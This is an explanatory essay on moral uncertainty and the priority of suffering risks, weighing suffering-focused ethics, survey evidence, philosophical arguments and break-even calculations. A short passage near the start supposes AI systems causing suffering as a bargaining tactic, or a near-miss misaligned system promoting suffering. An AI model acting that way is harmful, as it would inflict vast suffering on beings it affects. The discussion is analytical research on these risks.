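# Does moral uncertainty tell against prioritizing suffering risks (s-risks)?

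## S-risks, suffering-focused ethics and the objection from moral uncertainty

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. A small group of researchers argues that anyone who wants to improve the long-term future should make preventing such events a top priority, alongside or even ahead of preventing human extinction. Many of them also hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering, especially severe suffering, over creating happiness or other goods. This seems to be a minority position in moral philosophy, which invites an objection from moral uncertainty. Nobody knows for certain which moral view is correct, and someone who divides their confidence among the serious candidates will give suffering-focused ethics only a little of it. According to the objection, they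 should therefore give s-risks a low priority too.

### What counts as an s-risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor give the definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) and credit the writer Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term. By "significant" they mean significant relative to expected future suffering, excluding any that nobody today can affect. Happiness elsewhere does not cancel an s-risk. In their example, an event creates 10^25 unhappy individuals in a future with 10^35 happy ones. That future has ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one, and most people might call it wonderful, but the event is still an s-risk. It is not an existential risk, which usually means a threat of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

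In the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel instead compares s-risks with the past, defining them as severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Past suffering is easier to picture than expected future suffering, but the choice of comparison affects how likely s-risks seem, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in its profile *S-risks*. The organisation considers some future suffering very likely, potentially vastly more than Earth has yet seen, simply because there may be so many more individuals, but it considers outcomes worse than extinction very unlikely.

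Tobias Baumann's typology, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adopts, sorts s-risks by how they come about. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a side effect, as when a civilisation runs its economy on digital workers that can suffer and nobody makes the sacrifices needed to spare them. In an agential s-risk, someone intends the suffering, as a sadistic dictator might with the technology to torture on an enormous scale. A natural s-risk arises without any agent. For example, wild animals might be starving and being killed by predators on a great many planets that no civilisation has reached.

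Advanced AI gets more attention in this literature than any other cause. Anyone can copy software, so AI systems could scale up a task far beyond what human labour allows, and a system with stable goals could pursue them for a very long time. The guide describes several routes from there to an s-risk:

- AI systems with incompatible goals may fail to reach a compromise and then cause suffering as a tactic, even if none of them values suffering in itself.
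- A near miss in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) could be worse than a wide miss. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. A system that has almost learned to care about it, however, might through one error end up promoting it. OpenAI ran into a low-stakes version when a bug led a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly, the reverse of what the developers wanted.
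- Malevolent people could use AI to entrench their power and to inflict harm.
- If digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute, their owners could exploit them in astronomical numbers, as workers or as subjects in scientific simulations.

Alignment research would deal with only part of this list, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey a sadist.

### Who gives s-risks priority

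Tomasik's and Gloor's essays shaped the position, and two organisations now do most of the work on it. One of them, the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a British charity. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its purpose as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI in order to reduce s-risks. Its *Summer Update 2026* describes two streams of research. The empirical stream studies how language models acquire personality traits, and the staff have recently narrowed it to malevolent traits. The conceptual stream studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way AI systems bargain that should leave no party worse off, even where bargaining would otherwise end in conflict.

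The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), to which Baumann belongs, takes a broader approach. On its *About us* page, it lists avoiding astronomical amounts of intense suffering as its main priority for the long-term future, but in its *Strategic plan* it says it is agnostic about how best to influence transformative AI. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025*, it announced plans for another introductory fellowship on s-risks in 2026 and more research on both s-risks and suffering-focused ethics. The field is tiny, with fewer than 50 people worldwide working explicitly on s-risks, according to 80,000 Hours. For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise $400,000 and CRS $200,000.

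Both organisations connect this priority with their ethics. In *A new course*, the Center for Reducing Suffering calls suffering-focused ethics the backbone of its work. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes a milder position on its *About us* page, where it says that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering, and that it pursues its focus within a "commonsensical value pluralism". A person could agree with that statement and still think that enough happiness does outweigh suffering.

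### Varieties of suffering-focused ethics

Classical utilitarianism is the view that one should maximize total happiness minus total suffering, with equal weight on each. Suffering-focused views depart from it, some much more than others.

A weak suffering-focused view lets happiness outweigh suffering, but raises the exchange rate, which is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. On the strict lexical view, happiness has value, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. A lexical threshold view lets happiness outweigh minor pains, but not suffering beyond a certain severity. On the absolute view, only suffering counts, and happiness has no value of its own.

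One test case distinguishes these views. A button will give a billion existing people a year of bliss each. Would you press it if doing so harmed no one, if it gave one person a pinprick, or if it caused one person to be tortured for a year?

| View | No cost | One pinprick | One year of torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Press | Press | Press |
| Weak | Press | Press | Press, unless the exchange rate is above a billion |
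| Lexical threshold | Press | Press | Refuse |
| Lexical | Press | Refuse | Refuse |
| Absolute | Indifferent | Refuse | Refuse |

The table stipulates that a year of bliss and a year of torture count as one unit each, since an exchange rate means little without such a stipulation. With so large a crowd, a weak view and classical utilitarianism usually agree, but they can disagree when the crowd is smaller. If only 500 people would receive the bliss, a classical utilitarian still accepts the year of torture, while someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 to 1 refuses.

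The Asymmetry in population ethics is a separate idea because it concerns which lives to create. It holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, but creating a life with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. Suppose the button instead creates a billion happy people and one miserable person. A classical utilitarian would press it, but someone who accepts the Asymmetry, at least on the most straightforward reading, would not, because the happy lives add nothing to outweigh the miserable one. The same person might still press the original button, because the people it benefits already exist.

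For this reason the Center on Long-Term Risk guide lists the Asymmetry alongside suffering-focused views rather than as one of them. But the Asymmetry has much the same implications for the far future, where nearly all the lives at stake have yet to begin. Writers on s-risks cover both with the broader term "downside-focused", which describes any view that in practice recommends mainly preventing very bad futures. They call a view "upside-focused" if it recommends mainly securing very good ones.

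### Moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, not about the facts. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would burn his letters unread. She knows that he is dead, that nobody would ever find out if she read them, and that she would enjoy reading them, but she does not know whether a promise to a dead person still binds. If she thinks it 40 percent likely that it does, her credence in that view (her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.4.

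She might still burn the letters, because breaking a binding promise would be a serious wrong and unsatisfied curiosity is a small loss. So the best choice under moral uncertainty need not be the one her most probable view recommends. Philosophers disagree about how to turn credences into a decision. One prominent rule, expected choiceworthiness, averages an option's value across moral views, weighting each by its credence.

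### The case for an s-risk focus and the objection to it

The case for prioritizing s-risks has three parts, as Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, lays it out.

The first is longtermism. Future beings matter as much as present ones and will probably vastly outnumber them, so people who want to do good should focus on how the long-term future goes. The main worry is whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions that far ahead.

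The suffering focus holds that work on the long-term future should prioritise avoiding severe suffering or other large-scale harm over goals such as ensuring a flourishing civilisation. Baumann notes that one can defend this on normative grounds, by giving suffering more moral weight, or on empirical grounds, by arguing that suffering is likely enough, or easy enough to prevent, to deserve the effort.

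The last part is the worst-case focus. Baumann compares a future without severe suffering, a future with about as much as today, and a future with suffering on an astronomical scale. He claims that preventing the worst future does more good, even after allowing for its lower probability, because the gap between today's level and the astronomical one is so much larger than the gap between today's level and zero. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that today's level is 1 unit and the astronomical level is a million. Eliminating today's level of suffering with certainty prevents 1 unit, while lowering the probability of the astronomical future by one in 100,000 prevents about 10 in expectation.

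Baumann treats all three as matters of degree. He finds each "plausible, but not unassailable", endorses a moderate version of each, and concludes that s-risks deserve moderate priority.

The objection from moral uncertainty applies to the normative defence of focusing on suffering, not to longtermism or the focus on worst cases. Someone could accept that the far future matters most, and that most of the preventable suffering there lies in the worst outcomes, and still prefer to work on securing a flourishing civilisation.

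The objection from moral uncertainty appears more in fragments than as a complete argument. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions, and disputes, the impression that s-risks are a priority only for people with suffering-focused views. A commenter in a LessWrong thread on Daniel's talk, *S-risks*, came closer to making the objection. The commenter rejected the idea that s-risks are a "million times worse" than existential risks, and added that responsible use of moral uncertainty tends to push people away from "this kind of fanatical view". The commenter granted that anyone who accepted the million-to-one ratio should worry predominantly about s-risks. The commenter was thus objecting to an extreme weighting of suffering, and did not discuss a modest one.

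Two similar arguments are easy to confuse with this one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk guide, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction because survival preserves option value, which means keeping choices open for better-informed people to make later. That argument does not depend on low credence in suffering-focused ethics. The guide's own position is that moral uncertainty favours s-risk work, since most views agree that severe suffering is bad. 80,000 Hours also ranks extinction risks above s-risks, but partly because it thinks s-risks are much less likely, which is a judgement about facts.

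With its steps made explicit, the objection is this:

1. S-risks deserve priority only if suffering-focused ethics is true.
2. Suffering-focused ethics deserves low credence.
3. A cause's priority should fall in proportion to the credence of the views that favour it.
4. Therefore, s-risks deserve low priority.

(4) follows from (1), (2) and (3). Premise (1) is about what moral views recommend, and a single credible view outside the suffering-focused family that also put s-risks near the top would be a counterexample. Premise (2) is about how credible the family is as a whole, from weak views with a modest exchange rate to the absolute view. Premise (3) is a rule for turning credences into priorities. For example, a donor might give their whole budget to s-risk work if certain that suffering-focused ethics is true, and nothing if certain that it is false. Under (3), that donor should give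 a tenth of the budget if their credence in suffering-focused ethics is 0.1.

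## How much credence suffering-focused views deserve

Premise (2), that suffering-focused ethics deserves low credence, gets much of its appeal from the impression that few people hold such views. But how many people hold a view is evidence about how likely it is to be true only under certain conditions.

As an invented example, suppose someone has credence 0.5 in a view and learns that a philosopher who gets such questions right 60 percent of the time rejects it. Their credence should fall to 0.4. If ten such philosophers reject it independently, it should fall below 0.02. But if nine of the ten copied the tenth, it should fall only to 0.4. So the number of people who accept or reject a view is good evidence when they are reliable on the question and reached their answers independently.

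It is doubtful that those conditions hold here. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Toby Ord writes that he knows of no mainstream philosopher who has ever supported negative utilitarianism, the utilitarian form of suffering-focused ethics. He adds that in universities it mainly serves as a rival to classical utilitarianism that teachers of introductory classes mention, criticise and discard. Students who learn the theory together with its rejection are hardly judging it independently. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), Magnus Vinding suggests that opinion may also be distorted because the view is disturbingly dark and expressing it could damage a person's social life and career.

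The number of philosophers who hold suffering-focused views is also in dispute. Simon Knutsson (2016) lists several who have endorsed negative utilitarianism or something close to it, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who counted themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family". A person can also give suffering extra weight without being a utilitarian. Vinding names W. D. Ross, G. E. Moore and Karl Popper as examples, and thinks that giving suffering extra weight has more support in academic philosophy than weighing suffering and happiness equally. He may be right, but his evidence is a list of examples, and nobody appears to have polled philosophers on the point. Classical utilitarianism would do badly in such a poll too. Ord, who is very sympathetic to utilitarianism, grants that it is not widely accepted.

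### What the public thinks

The evidence about the general public is better. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world containing extreme happiness, similar to falling in love, and extreme unhappiness, similar to being tortured. Some were asked what percentage of the people would need to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. Others were asked what percentage of the time each person would need to be happy. The average answer to both questions was about 75 percent, or three parts happiness to one part unhappiness.

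Participants may have answered this way because they thought torture was more intense than falling in love, not because they held a weak suffering-focused view. In a later experiment with 278 participants, the researchers therefore made both experiences mild and stipulated that they were equally intense. The average answer fell to about 61 percent, a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered either 50 or 51, much as a classical utilitarian would. The average participant thus held a weak suffering-focused view with a very low exchange rate.

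The required share of happy people may be higher when the suffering is severe, as it is in s-risks. Another 356 participants, using a scale from −100 to +100, required 72 percent of people to be happy when happiness and suffering were both extreme, and 65 percent when both were mild. The difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Caviola and colleagues also describe a small pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, who asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and all but one of those asked how many beneficiaries it would take said that no number would be enough. Their answers resemble a lexical threshold view. But the sample is tiny, and people may refuse to hurt one person for the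 benefit of others without thinking the outcome worse.

Survey evidence counts against the Asymmetry about creating lives. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no difference, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Participants thought the first addition was about as good as the second was bad. But as *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out, someone can think happy lives are good and still deny that they outweigh extremely bad ones, so the result doesn't refute lexical views.

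Vinding also cites the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) as a sign that the public leans towards an asymmetry. The survey was a web poll that anyone could join, so it is poor evidence about the general public.

Even the experiments are weak evidence about which view is true. Participants in some of them preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world as long as average welfare rose, a preference few philosophers would share. The results do make it hard to dismiss every suffering-focused view as eccentric, but they lend much less support to the stronger versions.

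### Ord's arguments and the replies

Ord argues that such views are false, taking each variety in turn. Against the absolute view, he imagines a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes as their only mild pleasures. Someone who thinks that only suffering counts has no reason to prevent this. The strict lexical view avoids that result because it lets happiness break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. But it implies that we should destroy everyone's bliss if that would prevent one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn.

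Vinding replies that both stories rely on an attachment to the status quo. He would start with no world and choose between creating blissful people and creating people who are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing. It is not clear to him that choosing the second world would be wrong. His version removes the sense that anyone is being robbed, but both views still have implications that are hard to believe. The absolute view implies indifference between the two worlds, and the lexical view implies that avoiding one pinprick is reason enough to forgo any amount of bliss.

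Ord's argument against the lexical threshold view uses a sequence of levels of suffering, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If a million people suffering at one level is only finitely many times as bad as a million suffering at the level below, then a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks, and so as a single pinprick. Defenders of the threshold view agree that some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so enough happiness should outweigh the agony too. Ord says that to block the argument, they must hold either that a barely detectable increase in intensity, or one more pinprick, makes things infinitely worse, or that at some point no amount of extra happiness can add even a tiny amount of value.

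Knutsson denies that the break must be sharp. Severe suffering might shade gradually into mild suffering, just as some people are bald even though no single hair separates them from everyone else. He also mentions a possible ceiling on the value of happiness. If happiness can never be worth more than a million units, it can outweigh suffering with a disvalue of 500,000 but not suffering with a disvalue of 2 million. Vinding objects that Ord assumes that real numbers can represent all value and that one can add them up, which already rules out lexical views. These replies show that the threshold view isn't absurd, but they give no positive reason to believe it.

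Weak views let happiness outweigh suffering, so none of this applies to them. Ord calls them incoherent because happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit, but Knutsson and Vinding reply that classical utilitarianism has the same problem. In his main argument, Ord measures both by how much they contribute to a person's wellbeing. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the trade is morally bad, by 50 to 10, even though it leaves everyone better off.

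One of Knutsson's answers is to measure happiness and suffering by intensity. Suffering may be worse for a person than equally intense happiness is good for them, so the trade need not be in anyone's interest. This avoids the contradiction, but it implies that people who would gladly make the trade are wrong about their own good. Many participants in the equal-intensity experiment seem willing to accept that implication. They agreed that the people in the imagined world would themselves regard an hour of each experience as neutral overall, yet on average they still asked for about 50% more happiness than suffering.

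Ord also endorses the best-known objection, that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even violently, to end its suffering. Knutsson points out that classical utilitarians face a similar charge, because their theory seems to permit killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. Vinding adds that one can combine extra weight on suffering with other values that forbid destroying the world. The objection is therefore strong against pure negative utilitarianism but weak against the "commonsensical value pluralism" of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

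Ord's essay justifies low credence in the absolute and strict lexical views. It gives some reason to doubt threshold views, and much less reason to doubt views that apply a modest exchange rate between suffering and happiness. Ord finds it "perfectly reasonable" for a classical utilitarian to believe that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to do good.

### An argument for suffering that nothing outweighs

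Rejecting the threshold view has costs of its own. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a version of it from assumptions that many of its opponents would find plausible. The two main ones are:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives one adds to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes the outcome worse overall.

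He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

If one tortured life were no worse than a thousand lives that fall just short of being worth living, then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 of the milder ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion milder ones, which contradicts (1). The same reasoning works for any other number in place of a thousand, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of the milder ones.

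By (2), for any number of blissful lives, adding them to the world together with enough of the milder bad lives would make it worse. A single tortured life is worse than all of those milder bad lives together. So adding one tortured life along with any number of blissful lives also makes the world worse.

Mogensen does not claim that we should accept this conclusion. He thinks its most serious problem is that it appears to make human extinction desirable, since at least one future life will almost certainly be bad enough. But avoiding the conclusion also has unattractive implications. Someone who rejects (1) will naturally end up with the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, on which ten billion lives of unrelieved agony are better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Someone who rejects (2) must say that certain lives are good enough to justify adding any number of lives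 that are only just not worth living. Even if we give up the assumption that we can rank any two populations, it still follows that no amount of happiness can outweigh some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, and Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 future people.

A person should be at least as confident in the conclusion of a valid argument as they are that all its assumptions are true. Someone who gives each of the five assumptions a credence of 0.8, and treats them as independent, should therefore give the threshold view a credence of at least about 0.33. If they find the conclusion incredible, they could instead lower their credence in the assumptions. A committed classical utilitarian will do this, because classical utilitarianism implies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

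Ord's position and Mogensen's argument differ on whether enough mild harms always add up to something worse than a severe one. If they do, Ord's chain of small steps succeeds and (1) is false. Neither side has a decisive argument, so a credence near zero in the threshold view is hard to defend.

### Which way uncertainty pushes, and how far

Even someone who remains confident in classical utilitarianism may have reason to give suffering extra weight. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) observe that some plausible views treat relieving suffering as more important than promoting happiness, while others treat the two as equally important. They claim that no reasonable view treats relieving suffering as less important. An uncertain person should therefore favour relieving suffering more often than a classical utilitarian would. The argument has support from both sides of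 the debate over negative utilitarianism, since Ord is a critic of the view and Knutsson lists Bykvist as a sympathiser.

Suppose someone has credence 0.8 in classical utilitarianism and 0.2 in a weak suffering-focused view that counts a unit of suffering five times as much as a unit of happiness. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, the average weight of a unit of suffering is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8.

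To simplify, MacAskill and colleagues assume that each theory ranks all the options and specifies how much better one is than another, and that these differences can be compared across theories. They also set aside "fanaticism", in which a tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes determines the decision. Lexical views fit these assumptions poorly because they have no finite exchange rate to average, so the argument works best for weak views.

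The claim that no reasonable view gives happiness more weight than suffering is plausible but not certain. A retributivist may think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but that does not make innocent suffering matter less. People who say that hardship gives life depth usually value the depth and not the pain. A harder case would be a view on which great happiness has a special worth that no suffering can match. Few people seem to defend such a view, but even a little credence in one can matter. Suppose someone has credence 0.75 in equal weights, 0.2 in a view on which suffering counts 1.5 times as much as happiness, and 0.05 in a view on which happiness counts five times as much as suffering. If happiness is the fixed unit, suffering gets an average weight of 1.06 and counts slightly more than happiness. If suffering is the fixed unit, happiness gets an average weight of 1.13 and counts more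 than suffering.

MacAskill and colleagues also warn against applying such arguments to one issue in isolation. For example, vegetarianism may not be the morally safe choice it appears to be, because on the view that it is good to create happy animals, buying meat from well-treated ones could be better. The warning also applies to the long-term future. By similar reasoning, they conclude that an uncertain person should place some value on art and nature for their own sake, and on creating people whose lives are good enough. Both give that person reasons to want a large, flourishing civilisation, and these reasons could offset some or all of the extra weight on suffering.

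If no credible view gives happiness more weight than suffering, the argument shows that suffering should get more than equal weight, but not how much more. Suppose happiness has a fixed weight of 1, and someone has credence 0.2 in a weak suffering-focused view and 0.8 in equal weights. If the weak view counts suffering 1.5 times as much as happiness, the average weight of suffering is 1.1. If it counts suffering 1,000 times as much, the average is about 201. A credence of 0.2 in "suffering-focused ethics" could mean either, so premise (2) doesn't determine how much weight suffering should get until someone specifies which suffering-focused views they find credible.

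## Whether agreement that suffering is bad makes s-risks a priority

According to premise (1), s-risks deserve priority only if suffering-focused ethics is true. The usual reply is that people can think astronomical suffering would be terrible without accepting suffering-focused ethics. The beginner's guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk applies this reply to moral uncertainty, arguing that moral views differ about what is worth creating, but most imply that severe suffering should be prevented. Reducing s-risks might therefore be an uncertain person's best option even if it is not the top priority on most moral views, including the one they find most plausible.

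Agreement that something is bad doesn't settle how much it matters, which weakens this reply. S-risks compete with other things that nearly everyone cares about. Baumann calls it uncontroversial that avoiding suffering is of great importance, then concedes that this is "arguably also true for some other goals". Preventing human extinction is one such goal. Lukas Gloor points out that it matters both to people who want a vast, flourishing future and to people who simply don't want their families to die.

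Reducing s-risks may still have wider support than reducing extinction risk. On some downside-focused views, human survival is bad on balance because it would allow humans to spread suffering through space. Gloor thinks that preventing pandemics and nuclear war looks unpromising and possibly harmful from a purely downside-focused perspective, though he says that people with such views should not increase extinction risk. Few views give comparable grounds for opposing s-risk reduction, provided it removes the suffering and leaves the rest of the future intact. If 1 percent of an otherwise happy civilisation were in agony, almost everyone would want to help them, but very few would want to prevent the whole civilisation from existing.

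Agreement that suffering is bad gives a morally uncertain person a reason to put some effort into s-risks, but it doesn't show that s-risks should come first. The guide grants that on some views, including classical utilitarianism, securing a flourishing future can take priority if s-risks are improbable enough.

### Where the largest gap lies

Gloor (2018) uses four imaginary futures of equal length to show how people who agree about suffering can still have different priorities. In "business as usual", life on Earth continues as it is now, with its poverty, disease and factory farms, and there is no suffering elsewhere. In "astronomical suffering", a civilisation spreads through space and creates a vast population with little or no happiness. Ninety percent of these beings suffer at medium intensity, and the rest suffer strongly or unbearably. In "small paradise", everyone on Earth is always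 happy. "Astronomical paradise" is the same, but across many galaxies.

Nearly everyone would rank astronomical suffering as the worst future and astronomical paradise as the best. But they would disagree about how much better one future is than another, and priorities depend on those differences. Gloor also considers a flawed paradise, in which most lives are happy but perhaps 1 percent are in constant misery.

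| Kind of view | Largest gap | Position of the flawed paradise |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-focused | Small paradise to astronomical paradise | Close to astronomical paradise |
| Weakly downside-focused | Astronomical suffering to business as usual | Near business as usual |
| Strongly downside-focused | Astronomical suffering to business as usual | Well towards astronomical suffering |

Gloor classifies classical utilitarianism as upside-focused for an empirical reason. The view weights happiness and suffering equally, and he thinks there is more happiness to create in the future than expected suffering to prevent. If the future looked bad enough, classical utilitarianism would be downside-focused.

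Gloor guesses that a view becomes downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as around 100 times as important as creating optimised happiness, though he also mentions 1,000 times to be conservative. Both figures are far above the ratio of about 3 to 1 that Caviola and colleagues found when they asked people about torture and falling in love. On Gloor's estimate, many people with weak suffering-focused views should still work mainly on securing a good future.

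Like any exchange rate, these figures depend on the units. Gloor compares the best happiness and the worst suffering that advanced technology could produce, and nobody has experienced either. In humans, the worst suffering seems stronger than the greatest happiness, but this may only be a result of how we evolved. An animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would stop looking for food, while few would be tempted to give themselves unlimited pain, so there was more selection pressure to limit pleasure. Future minds might not have that limit. Others think that happiness, however intense, would lack the moral urgency of extreme suffering.

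People can reach a downside-focused view without giving suffering extra weight. They might accept the Asymmetry, or they might think that each additional happy life matters less as the number of happy lives grows, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the last. Someone with the second view might think that galaxies full of happy people would be only a little better than a small paradise on Earth, but that galaxies full of misery would be vastly worse than misery on one planet.

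These are counterexamples to premise (1), but they weaken the objection only slightly, because its defender can replace "suffering-focused" with "downside-focused" and argue that this larger family of views deserves low credence too. A classical utilitarian who prioritized s-risks would be a more serious problem for the objection.

### A break-even rule

Suppose, using invented numbers, that paradise would contain 100 units of happiness and the astronomical-suffering future 100 units of suffering. Extinction and a neutral future both count as zero. The same effort can either move 1 percentage point of probability from extinction to paradise, or move 0.1 percentage points from astronomical suffering to the neutral future. The first option produces 1 unit of happiness in expectation (0.01 × 100), and the second prevents 0.1 units of suffering (0.001 × 100). S-risk work is therefore better only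 on views that give a unit of suffering more than 10 times the weight of a unit of happiness.

Survival might also bring some suffering along with the happiness. Let *a* be the probability that the effort could move away from extinction, and *b* the probability that it could move away from astronomical suffering. If the surviving future contains *H* units of happiness and *U* units of suffering, and the astronomical-suffering future contains *S* units of suffering, then s-risk work wins when the exchange rate is above

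*aH* / (*bS* + *aU*).

The table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time.

| Assumptions | Break-even exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Original example | 10 |
| The surviving future also contains 10 units of suffering | 5 |
| S-risk work moves 0.5 of a point | 2 |
| S-risk work moves 0.5 of a point, and the surviving future also contains 60 units of suffering | 0.9 |
| S-risk work moves 0.001 of a point | 1,000 |

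A classical utilitarian has an exchange rate of 1, so in the fourth case they should choose s-risk work. They needn't think the future would be bad overall, since it would still contain more happiness than suffering. Premise (1) is therefore false even if "downside-focused" refers only to views that give suffering special moral weight. But the defender of the objection can retreat again and say that the actual facts are nothing like those in the fourth case.

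Much depends on how far a given effort could reduce s-risks. Few people work explicitly on them, so the best opportunities may still be available. The guide also suggests that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only part of the problem of controlling AI systems, such as coarsely steering their preferences. Making it very unlikely that AI systems disempower humanity may be much harder. But the neglect of s-risks is easy to exaggerate, since people who reduce political polarisation for other reasons may be reducing s-risks too. Baumann adds that future people may take up the problem themselves.

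The LessWrong commenter who rejected the "million times worse" claim was more pessimistic. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, and that the available ways of reducing them directly were perhaps 10 times less effective. Together these guesses give the break-even rate of 1,000 in the last row of the table, if equal amounts are at stake. He still thought research to understand s-risks better was probably worth some resources, even for people who weigh suffering and pleasure in a more ordinary way. This is a sensible use of the reply from agreement, because some initial research can be worthwhile on a possible catastrophe that almost everyone would want to avoid and hardly anyone has studied, even if it is no one's first priority.

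### Is the future likely to be good?

The break-even rate also depends on what the future would be like if humanity survived. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) first extrapolated from the present by modelling a civilisation like ours spreading through space with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals. Extrapolation evidently can't settle whether such a future would be good overall, because the result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight relative to humans.

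Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue mainly from what future agents will want. Those agents' preferences could resemble the ones we would have after careful reflection, oppose them, or concern something else entirely. Exact opposition seems unlikely because there are so many other things to want, so powerful agents should create what we value more often than what we think bad. They could still cause suffering as a side effect, as the people who built factory farms did when they wanted cheap meat and were mostly indifferent to the suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that such effects could be devastating, but conclude that spreading through space would have negative expected value only on relatively strongly "disvalue-focused" views, which give much more importance to preventing bad things than to creating good ones.

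Anthony DiGiovanni's critique challenges both their ethics and their forecast. His most interesting argument for people outside the suffering-focused camp is that good futures may be harder to create than bad ones. Many people think a good life requires more than pleasure. They might say that a world of intense but mindless pleasure would be only slightly good, while a world of intense pain would be very bad even if it contained nothing else. If so, a future in which most things went slightly wrong could contain little of what they value and still a great deal of suffering.

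DiGiovanni also disputes the assumption that humanity's descendants would devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to the reverse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz used this ratio to estimate whether those descendants would relieve more suffering in the universe than they caused. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most that one could justify, and using that ratio reverses the result. Neither ratio rests on much evidence, and the result depends on which one is used, so the estimate deserves little confidence.

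But he grants that reducing extinction risk is probably good on utilitarian views that value only one thing, such as happiness, and don't give suffering much more weight. Gloor also thinks classical utilitarians are right to be optimistic. He considers a near-perfect astronomical paradise about 40 times less likely than the whole range of space-faring futures with far less happiness, but he expects extremely good outcomes to be much more likely than extremely bad ones, because people will aim for them. So writers on the pessimistic side of the debate give some support to the case for optimism on classical utilitarian assumptions. That case is weaker for people who value complicated things that a civilisation could easily fail to achieve.

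All of this assumes that we can say something useful about the very distant future. Kruus (2025) doubts this in *Axiological Cluelessness*. He cites Philip Tetlock's research, in which the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined towards chance within about five years, whereas some arguments for preventing extinction assume that lives will be good for millions or billions of years. If we know nothing about whether the future will be good or bad, he argues, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. This doesn't necessarily make s-risk work better, because even if its advocates don't need to know whether the future as a whole will be good, they still need to know which actions now would make astronomical suffering less likely.

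A newer position weakens the case for prioritizing human survival over s-risk work. In *Introducing Better Futures*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill suggests that humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but that the future after survival will be less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. If, for illustration, the figures are exactly 80 and 10 percent, eliminating the risk to survival would gain 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), 36 times as much.

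If survival brings 10 units of happiness instead of 100, the break-even rate in the original example falls from 10 to 1, which makes s-risk work look much better compared with preventing extinction. But s-risk work must then also be compared with work to make good futures better, which MacAskill currently suspects generally deserves higher priority. In a footnote, he estimates that moral uncertainty justifies giving bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. He still ranks s-risk work lower, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create bad things, and partly because s-risks seem hard to reduce. He says he is "far from certain" and that s-risks might be the top priority given different values and estimates of tractability.

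MacAskill's footnote counts against both the objection and the simplest version of the reply. He already gives suffering extra weight because of moral uncertainty, but he still ranks s-risks lower, based on how common bad outcomes will be and how much anyone can do about them. So his ranking doesn't come from dismissing suffering-focused ethics, and his agreement that suffering is bad doesn't make s-risks his priority.

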